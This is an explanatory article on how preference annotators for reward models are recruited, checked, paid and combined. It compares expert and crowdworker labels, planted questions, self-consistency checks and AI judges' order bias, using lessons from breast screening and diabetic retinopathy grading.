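Preference annotators can qualify by passing a test. For InstructGPT, OpenAI checked whether applicants agreed with its researchers. Wang and colleagues report that applicants for Nvidia's first HelpSteer dataset, in 2023, had to pass a training course and preliminary assignments. Unlike a degree, such a test measures how people perform on the work itself. But somebody has to write the answer key, and when the questions concern taste, the test selects people who share that person's taste.

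A short test also gives unreliable results. Suppose applicants must answer 15 of 20 questions correctly. Someone who would be right 80% of the time in the long run has an 80% chance of passing, and someone who would be right 70% of the time has a 42% chance. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 75, their chances would be about 91% and 16%.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues added requirements for degrees, software experience and language fluency, but these didn't apply to the 18,638 general samples, which made up 46% of the dataset. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited those who judged general, science and coding prompts, and Translated, a translation company, recruited those who judged prompts in other languages.

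The annotators with credentials were no more consistent than the others. Weighted kappa was 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code, compared with 0.896 for the general samples. This is weak evidence against credentials, because the prompts differed and the researchers had already removed outlying answers. A degree could also improve accuracy without changing kappa.

The choice of vendor may also have affected the labels. Scale AI's annotators most often called one response "better", while Translated's expressed weaker preferences, with averages clustering around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to make stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, were easier and produced more similar responses. The coding prompts came from the same collection, yet their labels were as decisive as the science labels,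 which is some evidence against the second explanation. Having both vendors label the same few hundred pairs would be a better test.

Reward models trained on HelpSteer3 scored about ten percentage points higher than the best earlier ones on two benchmarks, but the annotators' credentials were only one of many changes. The dataset had more than four times as many samples as its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference, and the conversations before each response averaged 2,638 characters instead of 711. Many of the prompts came from a newer collection. The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score was also trained on the multilingual data, where the extra requirement for annotators was fluency rather than a degree.

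Wang and colleagues also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, despite having the strongest language models. This suggests the companies expected specialist labels to be worth the money, but it doesn't show how much the labels improved their models.

### Do experts and crowdworkers choose differently?

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) provides more direct evidence from MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of the 10,461 pairs. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs, including those where one chose a winner and the other a tie, although the dataset's makers had assumed that annotators within a group don't vary. Like the three psychiatrists, the experts were all qualified but often disagreed.

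When two annotators disagree, neither answer has a majority, so Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, made up of 9.2% (about 265 pairs) where they chose opposite winners and 14.4% where one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

The 9.2% is best read as the rate at which the two pools chose opposite winners among pairs where both were unanimous. Jha describes it as a floor, because pairs on which people agree are probably easier than the rest. But the rate across all 10,461 pairs depends on how split pools are counted. If a split counts as a tie, only the same 265 or so pairs have opposite winners, which is 2.5% of the total. If a split goes to whichever response appeared first, the rate is 29.8%.

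Two other comparisons give similar results. Jha also examined MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses judged by both the benchmark's authors and recruited experts. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared in-house annotators with several rounds of training to annotators hired from the general public.

| Comparison | Pairs | Different labels | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
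| Experts and crowdworkers, MultiPref (Jha) | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Authors and recruited experts, MT-Bench (Jha) | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% |
| Trained staff and outside annotators (Yan and colleagues) | 209 | 30% | 4.5% |

In all three, the pools disagreed more often about whether either response was better than about which one was. The samples in the last two rows are small, so 4.5% of 209 pairs is only about nine.

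These figures don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the type of annotator. Two crowdworkers would sometimes disagree with two other crowdworkers. Suppose that every annotator, expert or not, independently chooses the better response 80% of the time and never calls a tie. Two annotators will both choose it 64% of the time and both choose the worse one 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of pairs. With two annotators in each pool:

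Both pools unanimous: 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 0.46

Opposite winners: 2 × 0.64 × 0.04 ≈ 0.05

The identical pools would name opposite winners on about 11% of the unanimous pairs, more than the 9.2% Jha found. This estimate is imprecise because real pairs vary in difficulty, but it shows that ordinary inconsistency could produce a result of this size. The MT-Bench figures also suggest this, since two groups of knowledgeable people chose opposite winners almost as often as experts and crowdworkers did. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would need at least four experts per pair, to compare two experts with two others.

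Jha's data do contain signs of a smaller, systematic difference. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Each model appears in roughly 3,500 comparisons, so random disagreement alone would typically change its win rate by about one point. Jha's rule for breaking ties may explain some of the rest. Three AI judges also agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 points more often than with the experts.

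None of this shows which pool was right. An expert may have noticed a mistake that the crowdworkers missed, or may have preferred a more technical answer. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by including pairs whose answers they can check, such as code they can run.

### Why the ranking stayed the same

Jha also ranked the six language models in MultiPref by how often their responses won, once using the experts' labels and once using the crowdworkers'. The two rankings were identical. This agreement depends heavily on the number of models and the distances between them, so it may not mean that the choice of annotators hardly matters.

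When the pools disagree, a model gains wins on some pairs and loses them on others, and most of these changes cancel out in its overall win rate. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the remaining changes exceed the gap between them. The gaps in this ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimated that switching pools changes the gap between two models with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If these changes follow a normal distribution, the two closest models had a 38% chance of swapping, and the two separated by 11.1 points had almost no chance.

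Models in a longer ranking are closer together, so switching annotator pools is more likely to change their order. Jha calculates that, if the models are evenly spaced over the same range of win rates, switching pools would move at least one model 28% of the time in a ranking of six, 86% in a ranking of ten, and almost always in a ranking of twenty.

The 28% can't be the actual ranking's chance of changing under this formula, because its closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. Applying the formula to the real gaps gives about 60%. Jha also repeatedly resampled the real pairs, again found a change 28% of the time, and treats the match as support for the formula. But resampling starts from the differences that occurred between the pools, whereas with the formula they are drawn anew, so the match may be a coincidence. The percentages for longer rankings are therefore rough, although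 crowding more models into the same range would make swaps more likely.

### What a change of pool could do to a reward model

Jha expects disagreement between pools to affect reward models more than rankings, because a reward model trains on each pair while a ranking averages over thousands of labels. Jha presents this as a conjecture and doesn't test it.

The contrast may be less sharp than Jha suggests, because a reward model also combines evidence from many pairs. If experts and crowdworkers disagree at random, many of their opposing labels will cancel out, and the reward model will mainly learn smaller reward gaps between responses. Consistent disagreement is more serious. If crowdworkers favour longer responses and experts penalize factual errors, training on their labels will produce different rewards, and collecting more labels from either group won't remove the difference.

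Researchers could use MultiPref's existing labels to test whether experts and crowdworkers disagree because they want different things or because the experts label more accurately. They could train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers', using the same pairs, starting model and number of labels. They could then test both models on new pairs labelled by each pool and on pairs with checkable answers, repeating the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance. If each model did best on its own pool's labels, the pools probably want different things. If the expert-trained model did better on every test, the experts' labels were probably more accurate.

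A developer would also want to compare annotator pools at equal cost. If one expert is right 80% of the time, and three crowdworkers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the crowdworkers' majority label will be right 78% of the time. The three crowdworkers would then be a better buy if an expert cost more than three times as much as one crowdworker. The majority vote loses its advantage if the crowdworkers all lack the same knowledge, for instance about a dangerous drug interaction.

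### What researchers report about annotators

Research papers often omit the information needed to judge a pool of annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in leading language technology conferences and journals, using a language model to extract the details. On a smaller set of papers, the model's labels matched those people had agreed on after discussion about as well as individual people's labels matched one another.

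| Information in the paper | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Where the annotators came from | 90.4% |
| Their level of expertise | 86.5% |
| A named measure of agreement | about 40% |
| Guidelines detailed enough to reuse | 34.1% |
| Their language proficiency | 24.0% |
| How the researchers handled disagreements | about 24% |
| Whether annotators received training | 18.7% |

Majority voting was the most common way of handling disagreement, used in about 13% of all tasks. Annotators discussed disagreements until they reached consensus in about 5%, and an expert or additional annotator decided in about 3%. Some tasks had only one annotator, so there were no disagreements to resolve. Only 353 of the tasks asked people to compare or rank items, so the audit is a better guide to language research in general than to preference data.

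Crowdworkers supplied the labels for 47% of tasks in papers from 2018 to 2021, but only 25% in papers from 2022 to 2025. The share of tasks using annotators with specialized knowledge rose from 19% to 37%, although the language model classified expertise less reliably than most other details. Mentions of training rose less, from 13% to 21%.

A second audit, in which people read the papers, found similar gaps. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people judged long machine-written texts. Of the papers with more than one annotator, 51% reported how well the annotators agreed. Of all the papers, about 30% explained how the researchers resolved disagreements, and 22% described a procedure for ensuring annotation quality. The papers most often used three annotators. None used a power analysis, which calculates how many cases a study needs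 to detect a difference of a given size. The FDA, by contrast, asks sponsors to justify their number of cases.

Both audits counted what papers reported, not how well the work was done, so researchers may have taken steps they didn't report. But readers can't tell whether a panel was trained if the paper doesn't describe it. Most of what the FDA asks sponsors to report about truthers would fit in a paragraph. Mei and colleagues, for example, describe their own five annotators, including their education, several weeks of training and level of agreement.

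Releasing only the final labels also prevents other researchers from comparing pools later. Jha wanted to include two more datasets but couldn't. In one, a single person had judged each conversation, and the public version of the other, HelpSteer2, contained combined scores without identifying the annotators. A developer could avoid this problem by giving each annotator an anonymous number and recording their pool and vendor beside every label. It could also have both pools label the same random sample of pairs. If the pools picked opposite winners 9% of the time, a sample of 500 pairs would let the developer estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

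## Checking annotators while they work

An entry test measures someone's skill on the day they take it. Annotators who pass can later get tired, rush or drift from the instructions, and a radiologist who rarely sees a cancer can get worse at spotting one. Breast screening programmes therefore keep checking their readers after they qualify, and developers can adapt several of these checks for people who compare chatbot responses.

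### How breast screening monitors readers

The simplest check is a minimum caseload. The US minimum is 960 examinations every two years, or 480 a year, while the European minimum is 5,000 a year, according to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021).

Caseload rules don't measure accuracy, so programmes also use audits, which compare readers' judgments with what later happened to the patients. The National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005) explains that US inspectors check that every mammography facility has a system for recording these outcomes. In England, *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* requires radiologists in the screening programme to take part in audits, including reviews of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next appointment.

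Audits are slow because cancer is rare. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017), the 58 US radiologists with enough cancer cases to assess had each read, on average, 26 mammograms from women with cancer over three years. The average radiologist caught 87% of cancers. An estimate based on 26 cases has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so three years of data could barely distinguish an average reader from one who misses a quarter of cancers. False alarms are much easier to measure because the radiologists had also read thousands of mammograms from healthy women. At a National Academies workshop, the radiologist Barbara Monsees suggested using test sets to measure how many cancers US readers find and using audits to measure false alarms.

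A test set is a collection of past cases whose outcomes are known. Every breast screening reader in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, which provides a test set of 60 cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*). The cases are deliberately difficult, and the scheme discourages trainees from taking part. The English guidance calls for a yearly comparison of readers' test results with their performance on real patients.

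The organisers can also design a test to address a particular fault. In October 2021, when false alarms were rising, they offered an optional test set on harmless features that don't need further investigation. Chen and colleagues followed 317 readers who completed this set and the ordinary rounds before and after it. These readers recalled fewer women in the later round, though differences between the cases in the two rounds could explain part of the fall.

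### Do test scores predict real performance?

Miglioretti and colleagues gave 83 US radiologists one of four test sets, each with 109 mammograms, and 48 of them took a fifth set about two years later. The researchers compared the radiologists' ranking on the test with their ranking in ordinary practice using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. Across all the sets, the correlation was 0.15 for finding cancers and 0.14 for avoiding false alarms, and either could be due to chance.

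The choice of cases made a large difference. The sets with 30 cancers predicted almost nothing, while two sets with 15 cancers, a third of them subtle, gave a correlation of 0.46 for finding cancers. That estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.69. Obvious cancers are poor test questions because nearly everyone finds them. The true correlations may be stronger than these figures, because the researchers estimated each radiologist's real performance from few cancers.

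British results are also positive but modest. Miglioretti and colleagues cite a study of 39 PERFORMS readers with correlations of 0.29 to 0.41 on several measures. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared 447 readers and found that those who detected many cancers in practice scored higher on the test than those who detected few and raised many false alarms. A poor score is therefore a good reason to review someone's recent work, but a weak reason to dismiss them.

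People may also behave differently when they know they are taking a test. Miglioretti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added 100 cancers to the daily work of six radiologists, slowly enough that about 1% of cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test set where half the cases were cancers. The rarity of cancer in daily work may explain the difference, although the setting changed too. Either way, a check mixed into ordinary work gives a more realistic result than a separate test.

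### Planted questions

Preference projects can also check annotators with planted questions, which are pairs with known answers that a developer mixes in with the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a planted question needs a clear answer and should look like an ordinary one. If careful people would split evenly on a pair, the developer can't judge an annotator by a wrong answer. If the question stands out, annotators can concentrate on it and rush through everything else.

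Liu, Cai and colleagues find suitable pairs by picking those on which an existing reward model is most confident. For most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. Some answers remain doubtful, so they suggest that experts review the selection.

They tested the approach with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Some of the planted questions were realistic pairs, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check in surveys. The researchers compared annotators who answered every planted question correctly with those who missed at least one. The two groups' accuracy on ordinary pairs differed more when the planted questions were realistic than when they contained an instruction.

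A few questions with clear, known answers are enough to catch someone who is guessing. Suppose careful annotators give those answers 95% of the time. If a developer plants eight such questions and requires at least seven correct answers, 94% of careful annotators will pass and fewer than 4% of guessers will. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions, partly because annotators can learn to recognize a small set.

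These questions mainly measure attention. Since the reward model chose pairs with an obvious winner, a careful annotator with little knowledge will probably pass, much as most radiologists find an obvious cancer. An annotator who always picks the longer response might also pass, if the reward model has the same bias. To measure skill, a developer needs hard questions with definite answers. In medicine, biopsies provide those answers. A developer could plant a fluent response that gives the wrong dose of a drug, or a tidy program that crashes.

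### Spot checks by an expert

A developer can also have an expert relabel a sample of each annotator's pairs and count how often the two agree. This works poorly when careful people often disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a simple model in which an annotator pays attention to each pair with probability η (eta) and otherwise picks a response at random.

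Suppose 70% of careful people prefer response A on every pair in the sample. A careful annotator and a careful expert will both choose A 49% of the time and both choose B 9% of the time:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

Careful annotators therefore agree with the expert on 58% of pairs. A guesser agrees on 50%, so even complete carelessness lowers agreement by only eight points. A test that passes at most 5% of guessers and at least 80% of careful annotators needs about 240 expert checks per annotator.

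Real preference data can be just as difficult. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the minimum number of checks any method would need on four datasets. Three needed 100 to 500 checks to bring the errors down to a reasonable level, because many of their pairs were close calls. The fourth had clearer winners and needed far fewer. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly check would mean having experts relabel a few hundred of them, and a company that can afford this could have the experts label the data instead.

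### Asking the same question twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose self-consistency monitoring, in which annotators unknowingly label some pairs twice. If a careful annotator repeats their own choice 90% of the time and a guesser does so 50% of the time, requiring at least seven matches on eight repeated pairs would pass 81% of careful annotators and fewer than 4% of guessers. The method also allows for differences in taste, because it never compares one person's answers with another's.

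Eye specialists have also used repeated readings. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Gulshan et al., 2016), 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded photographs to train the software. At least seven board-certified ophthalmologists who had been highly consistent when grading the same image twice set the reference standard for testing it.

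A complete guesser is the easiest kind of careless annotator to catch. Someone who guesses on one pair in five looks much more like a careful annotator. Applying the same formulas and error rates to both cases gives these numbers:

| Annotator to detect | Expert checks needed | Repeated pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses on every pair | about 240 | 8 |
| Guesses on one pair in five | about 5,900 | about 120 |

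Self-consistency monitoring still needs far fewer checks, but its advantage depends on careful people repeating their choices. In one set of simulations, Liu, Wang and colleagues assumed they would do so 99% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often real users did. Participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with one response in each pair drawing on personal information. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers.

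| First answer | Same response preferred three days later | Test-retest consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people were judging answers to their own questions, yet they changed their minds, or could no longer choose, on nearly a third of the pairs. Because the sample is small, the overall share of pairs on which they kept their original choice could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%. The range could be wider still because the same ten people made all the judgements. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

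If 68% is typical of careful annotators, a developer would need about 45 repeated pairs, instead of eight, to identify a guesser. For slight preferences it would need about 200, close to the 240 expert checks in the earlier example. The scale also allowed ties, so a guesser would match less than half the time and somewhat fewer repeats might be enough. A developer should therefore repeat pairs on which the annotator expressed a strong preference. It should first measure how consistent its most trusted annotators are, because otherwise it can't tell whether a score of 68% comes from carelessness or from close choices.

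Self-consistency monitoring also misses any error that an annotator makes consistently. An annotator who always prefers the longer response will pass, as will one who believes that a dangerous dose is safe. So will someone who always clicks on the left-hand response, unless the developer swaps the two responses the second time. In the model, careless annotators answer at random, but a lazy person may find it easier to follow a simple rule. Gulshan and colleagues' choice of consistent graders had the same limitation, since a grader who overlooks the same early sign of disease every time is consistent.

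Conversely, an annotator who learns to check facts halfway through a project may correct an earlier mistake and lose points for changing their answer. Planted questions with checkable answers would show that this person had improved.

### Paying for careful work

A developer can tie annotators' pay to these checks, either with a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark or with a smaller payment for each check passed. Suppose a company shows an annotator eight pairs twice and offers $80 for making the same choice on at least seven. A careful annotator who repeats 90% of their choices would earn $65 on average, and someone guessing at random would earn about $3. But the careful annotator would still miss the bonus by chance about one time in five.

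If the company instead paid $20 per match and lowered the basic wage to compensate, a careful annotator would still earn over $60 more than a guesser on average. The standard deviation of a careful annotator's bonus would fall from $31 to $17. This smaller variation matters to the company because it has to pay people who dislike risk more when their income is uncertain.

More checks reduce the effect of luck under both schemes. If annotators could only work carefully throughout or guess every answer, a long enough test with a pass mark between their expected scores would separate them almost perfectly. But annotators can also put in slightly less effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that under a fixed bonus, an annotator comfortably above the pass mark has a reason to do this, and so ends up close enough to the mark for luck to matter again.

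The benchmark for each scheme is an ideal one in which the company can see exactly how attentive the annotator is. With n checks, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n when it pays per match, but only 1/√(n log n) when it pays a fixed bonus. Starting from 100 checks, a company paying per match would need 200 to halve its loss, and one paying a fixed bonus would need about 320. The theory describes how fast the losses shrink, not their size in dollars, so a fixed bonus may still be adequate for a short project.

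Both schemes reward whatever the check measures. If pay depends only on consistency, annotators can earn more by always preferring the longer response than by thinking hard about close choices. Basing part of the pay on planted questions, including some where the longer response contains an error, would make that strategy less profitable.

### Checking AI judges

AI judges need the same checks as human annotators, and medical researchers have already tested software on an exam designed for people. Radiology Business reports that they ran an AI system on 120 PERFORMS examinations that 552 human readers had also assessed. With its threshold set to match average human performance, the software caught 91% of cancers and correctly cleared 77% of the other cases, compared with 90% and 76% for the readers.

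Repeating a question may reveal little about an AI judge, because developers can set it to give the same answer every time. Swapping the order of the two responses is a better test. When Jha did this with three judges on pairs from MultiPref, they reversed their preference on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. A judge that always chose the first response would reverse on every pair, and one that chose at random without calling ties would reverse on about half. Jha describes a judgment made in only one order as close to a coin flip, which is accurate for the first judge but overstates the problem for the other two.

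The format of the answer mattered as well. Jha asked one judge for verdicts on 500 pairs, once inside a short piece of structured text and once as a bare answer, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The verdicts matched on only 47.2% of pairs. The judge switched from response A to response B on 146 pairs and from B to A on three. A developer who changes the output format partway through a project could therefore shift the labels without noticing.

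Jha had suspected that random errors were hiding part of the judges' tendency to side with crowdworkers over experts. If so, judges that reversed less often should have shown the tendency more clearly. They showed it less, with a gap of 6.9 percentage points for the judge that reversed most often, 5.2 for the next, and 3.7 for the one that reversed least, so Jha withdrew the explanation. Three judges are too few to establish a trend, and all were small enough to run on a single workstation, so the strongest models may reverse less often.

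A consistent judge can still be wrong about what people want. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave an AI judge the users' personal information and asked it to predict their strong preferences. It was right 59.6% of the time, little better than always giving the most common answer. The users' own inconsistency explains part of the shortfall, since they repeated only 73.9% of their strong preferences. But the judge also chose the personalized response substantially more often than they did. Comparing its choices with the users' revealed this bias, which swapping the order of the responses would not have done.

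Planted questions can reveal other faults if another model didn't choose them. If a reward model selects the pairs and supplies the answers, a judge with similar training may pass because it shares the reward model's biases. Pairs with deliberately inserted errors avoid this problem. They cost little to run, so a developer can use hundreds of them, show each pair in both orders, and repeat the test whenever it changes the judge, the prompt or the output format.

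## Combining several readings of the same case

Careful selection and monitoring make annotators more reliable, but good annotators still disagree. A project that collects several readings of a case has to combine them into one label or discard the case.

There are four main ways to do this. A majority vote takes the answer that most people gave independently. In arbitration, two people read the case, and a third, usually more senior, decides when they disagree. In adjudication, everyone first reads the case alone, and the group then discusses any disagreement until it reaches a consensus. Or the project can remove disputed cases. (Clinical trial teams often call the third reader an "adjudicator", although under these definitions that person is arbitrating.)

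### What each method keeps and loses

Suppose three annotators each pick the better of two responses 75% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and every pair is equally hard. All three will be right on 42% of pairs, and exactly two on another 42%:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

Their majority is therefore right 84% of the time. The same assumptions give these results for the other methods:

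| Method | Readings per pair | Pairs kept | Correct labels | What the label loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 | All | 84% | The size of the majority and the minority's reasons |
| Arbitration by someone right 75% of the time | 2.4 | All | 84% | Any answer the first two readers didn't give |
| Arbitration by someone right 90% of the time | 2.4 | All | 90% | Any answer the first two readers didn't give |
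| Adjudication | 3, plus discussion of 56% of pairs | All | 42% to 98% | The first answers, unless the project saves them |
| Removing pairs without a unanimous answer | 3 | 44% | 96% | Every disputed pair |

Arbitration by an equally skilled person is a majority vote in which the third person votes only when the first two disagree, so it gives the same accuracy for less work. A better arbitrator helps, but even a perfect one couldn't get above 94%, because the first two readers make the same mistake on 6% of pairs and the arbitrator never sees those.

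The result of adjudication depends on who persuades whom. If the majority always prevails, the labels are right 84% of the time, and paying for discussion adds no accuracy over a simple vote. If any reader with the right answer can convince the others, the group fails only when all three start out wrong, and accuracy rises to 98%. If a reader with the wrong answer always convinces the others, accuracy falls to 42%.

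Removing disputed pairs produces the cleanest labels of any method except a perfect discussion, but it discards more than half of the data. Because real pairs also vary in difficulty, most of the remaining pairs will be easy.

All of these gains depend on people making different mistakes. Suppose one pair in four contains an error that everybody overlooks, and people judge the other pairs perfectly. Each annotator is still right 75% of the time, and so is the majority, however many people vote. In a milder case, everyone misjudges one pair in five, and each annotator is right about 94% of the time on the rest. Individual accuracy is again 75%, but a majority of three reaches only 79%, and adding more annotators can't raise it past 80%. Arbitration and adjudication don't help with these pairs either, because nobody disagrees about them.

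### What three retina specialists missed

Eye researchers have compared majority votes with adjudication on the same images. For *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists independently grade 1,958 photographs for diabetic eye disease. The specialists then reviewed every image they disagreed on, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until they reached a consensus. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same images but took no part in the discussions.

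The consensus became the reference standard. The table shows how much of the moderate or worse disease in it each grader had found beforehand.

| Graders | Each person's sensitivity | Majority's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists | 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Other ophthalmologists | 74.9%, 75.2% and 76.4% | 83.8% |

The specialists' majority vote missed 25 (11.9%) of the 210 images that the consensus put in this category, and graded 22 of those 25 as showing no disease. False alarms were rare, with a specificity of 99.4%. Discussion changed 113 grades, raising 97 and lowering 16, so the specialists had mostly been overlooking signs of disease.

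Each ophthalmologist found about 75% of the disease and their majority found about 84%, which is close to the worked example. That suggests their oversights were largely independent, although with 210 images the majority's figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The comparison can't reveal disease that all three missed, because they discussed only the images on which they disagreed, so the consensus left it out too.

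The whole study is limited by using the adjudicated consensus as its reference standard, because the consensus would score 100% by definition. The 11.9% figure is how often discussion led the specialists to diagnose moderate or worse disease that their majority had not reported, and the study treats every such change as a correction. The same specialists also set the reference standard and had their own readings scored against it, which the FDA advises against in device studies.

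Most of the changes were still probably corrections. In another comparison, a retina specialist gave a likely reason for each of the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. In 69 cases the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, the tiny bulges that define mild disease. Another 39 involved artifacts, such as specks of dust on the lens that look like disease, and 30 involved confusion between a microaneurysm and a small haemorrhage. A second look can often settle such questions. But the specialist was explaining departures from the consensus and did not check it against a later examination of the patient.

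The discussions also made the grading rules more precise. The standard scale was unclear, for instance, on whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. Once the specialists agreed on narrower definitions, many of their earlier disagreements disappeared. They said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice.

The graders also discovered that they had been applying different rules for macular edema, a swelling that threatens central vision. Some had counted fatty deposits within two optic-disc widths of the centre of the retina, while the protocol set the limit at one. The team reassessed every affected image. A majority vote would have adopted whichever rule two of the three graders used, without anyone noticing. Even so, the adjudicated images used to develop the software followed the wider rule, while those used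 to test it followed the narrower one.

### Did adjudication improve the software?

Krause and colleagues trained their model on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades from a screening programme and from ophthalmologists. They kept 3,737 adjudicated photographs, about 0.2% of the total, for tuning, which meant choosing settings such as image resolution and network design rather than training the model directly.

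They attribute a substantial improvement to this small set. The next table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for detecting moderate or worse disease. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one.

| Model | AUC against the specialists' majority | AUC against their consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with higher resolution | 0.978 | 0.960 |
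| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The final model clearly improved, but it also had more training images, a newer network design and a higher resolution. No experiment isolates the effect of the adjudicated grades. The researchers could have measured it by tuning the same model twice on the same 3,737 images, once with consensus grades and once with majority grades. They also left open how adjudicating the training images themselves would affect the model.

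The study gives better evidence that the reference standard affects which model changes look worthwhile. For detecting mild or worse disease, raising the image resolution improved the AUC by only about 0.01 against majority grades. Against the consensus, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984, with narrower confidence intervals. A likely explanation is that a microaneurysm may cover one pixel or less at the lower resolution. If the majority grades omit these marks, a model that learns to detect them scores little better.

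The effect didn't hold for every task. For moderate or worse disease, higher resolution improved performance by 0.026 when measured against the majority grades and by 0.018 when measured against the consensus. A developer with a limited budget might still copy the general arrangement by training a reward model on ordinary labels and using a few thousand adjudicated pairs to choose between versions. This would make most sense for pairs containing errors that annotators often miss.

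### Would another panel reach the same consensus?

Whether a second group would reach the same answer is a better test than unanimity, because a group that discusses a case until everyone agrees will always be unanimous. Duggan and colleagues divided their six radiologists into two panels of three, which read the same chest X-rays and discussed them separately. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement between two individual radiologists, between the two panels' majorities, and between the panels' answers after discussion.

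| Finding | Individuals | Majorities | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Voting helped with every finding, but discussion clearly improved on voting for only two. Fractures are easy to miss but obvious once someone points them out, so the other radiologists usually accepted them at once. Counting a fracture as present if any of the three radiologists reported one took much less work than discussion and did equally well, with an alpha of 0.75.

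Disagreement about edema was more about the threshold for reporting it, and discussion brought the panels' thresholds closer together. Discussion didn't always make the panels more alike. Afterward, one panel still reported more of every abnormality except fractures, and it hedged more often about possible nodules. The two panels also reached opposite conclusions about one possible collapsed lung. Each panel had resolved most of its disputes within two rounds (88% across both panels), so quick agreement within one group doesn't guarantee that another group would agree.

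Panels don't need to meet in person. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared five panels of three retina specialists on 499 photographs. One panel adjudicated face to face. The other four worked online, with each specialist reviewing the disputed images in turn. Two of the online panels discussed only the overall grade, and their weighted kappas with the in-person panel were 0.948 and 0.943. The other two also used a rubric that broke the grade into specific features. Their kappas were 0.921 and 0.963, and they needed fewer rounds to agree.

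These scores are high partly because specialists agree on most photographs without discussion. In Krause and colleagues' study, the specialists' majority already had a weighted kappa of 0.91 with their eventual consensus, even though it missed 11.9% of the moderate or worse disease. The online method is a good substitute for a meeting, but measuring agreement on only the disputed images would test it harder.

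A written discussion can also help train other people. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten eye care professionals who weren't specialists received feedback on difficult cases. Reading the experts' discussions gave them a significantly better understanding of the correct diagnosis than learning only which of their labels were wrong. Preference annotators could likewise read discussions of difficult pairs before starting a project.

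A method can also look more reproducible because it leaves out difficult cases. In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018) at the Wisconsin Reading Center compared a majority vote, arbitration by a senior reader, and a single reader on photographs of 129 eyes. They repeated each method to see whether it gave the same grades. All three had weighted kappas above 0.8, and the majority vote had the highest.

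But the majority vote left 11% of the eyes without a usable grade, compared with 1.5% for the other methods. This may be partly because the scale has 12 steps, so three readers can easily choose three different grades. If the missing eyes were harder to grade, leaving them out would have raised the majority vote's kappa. Domalpally and colleagues recommend arbitration because it combines high agreement with little lost data.

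### Arbitration in cancer trials

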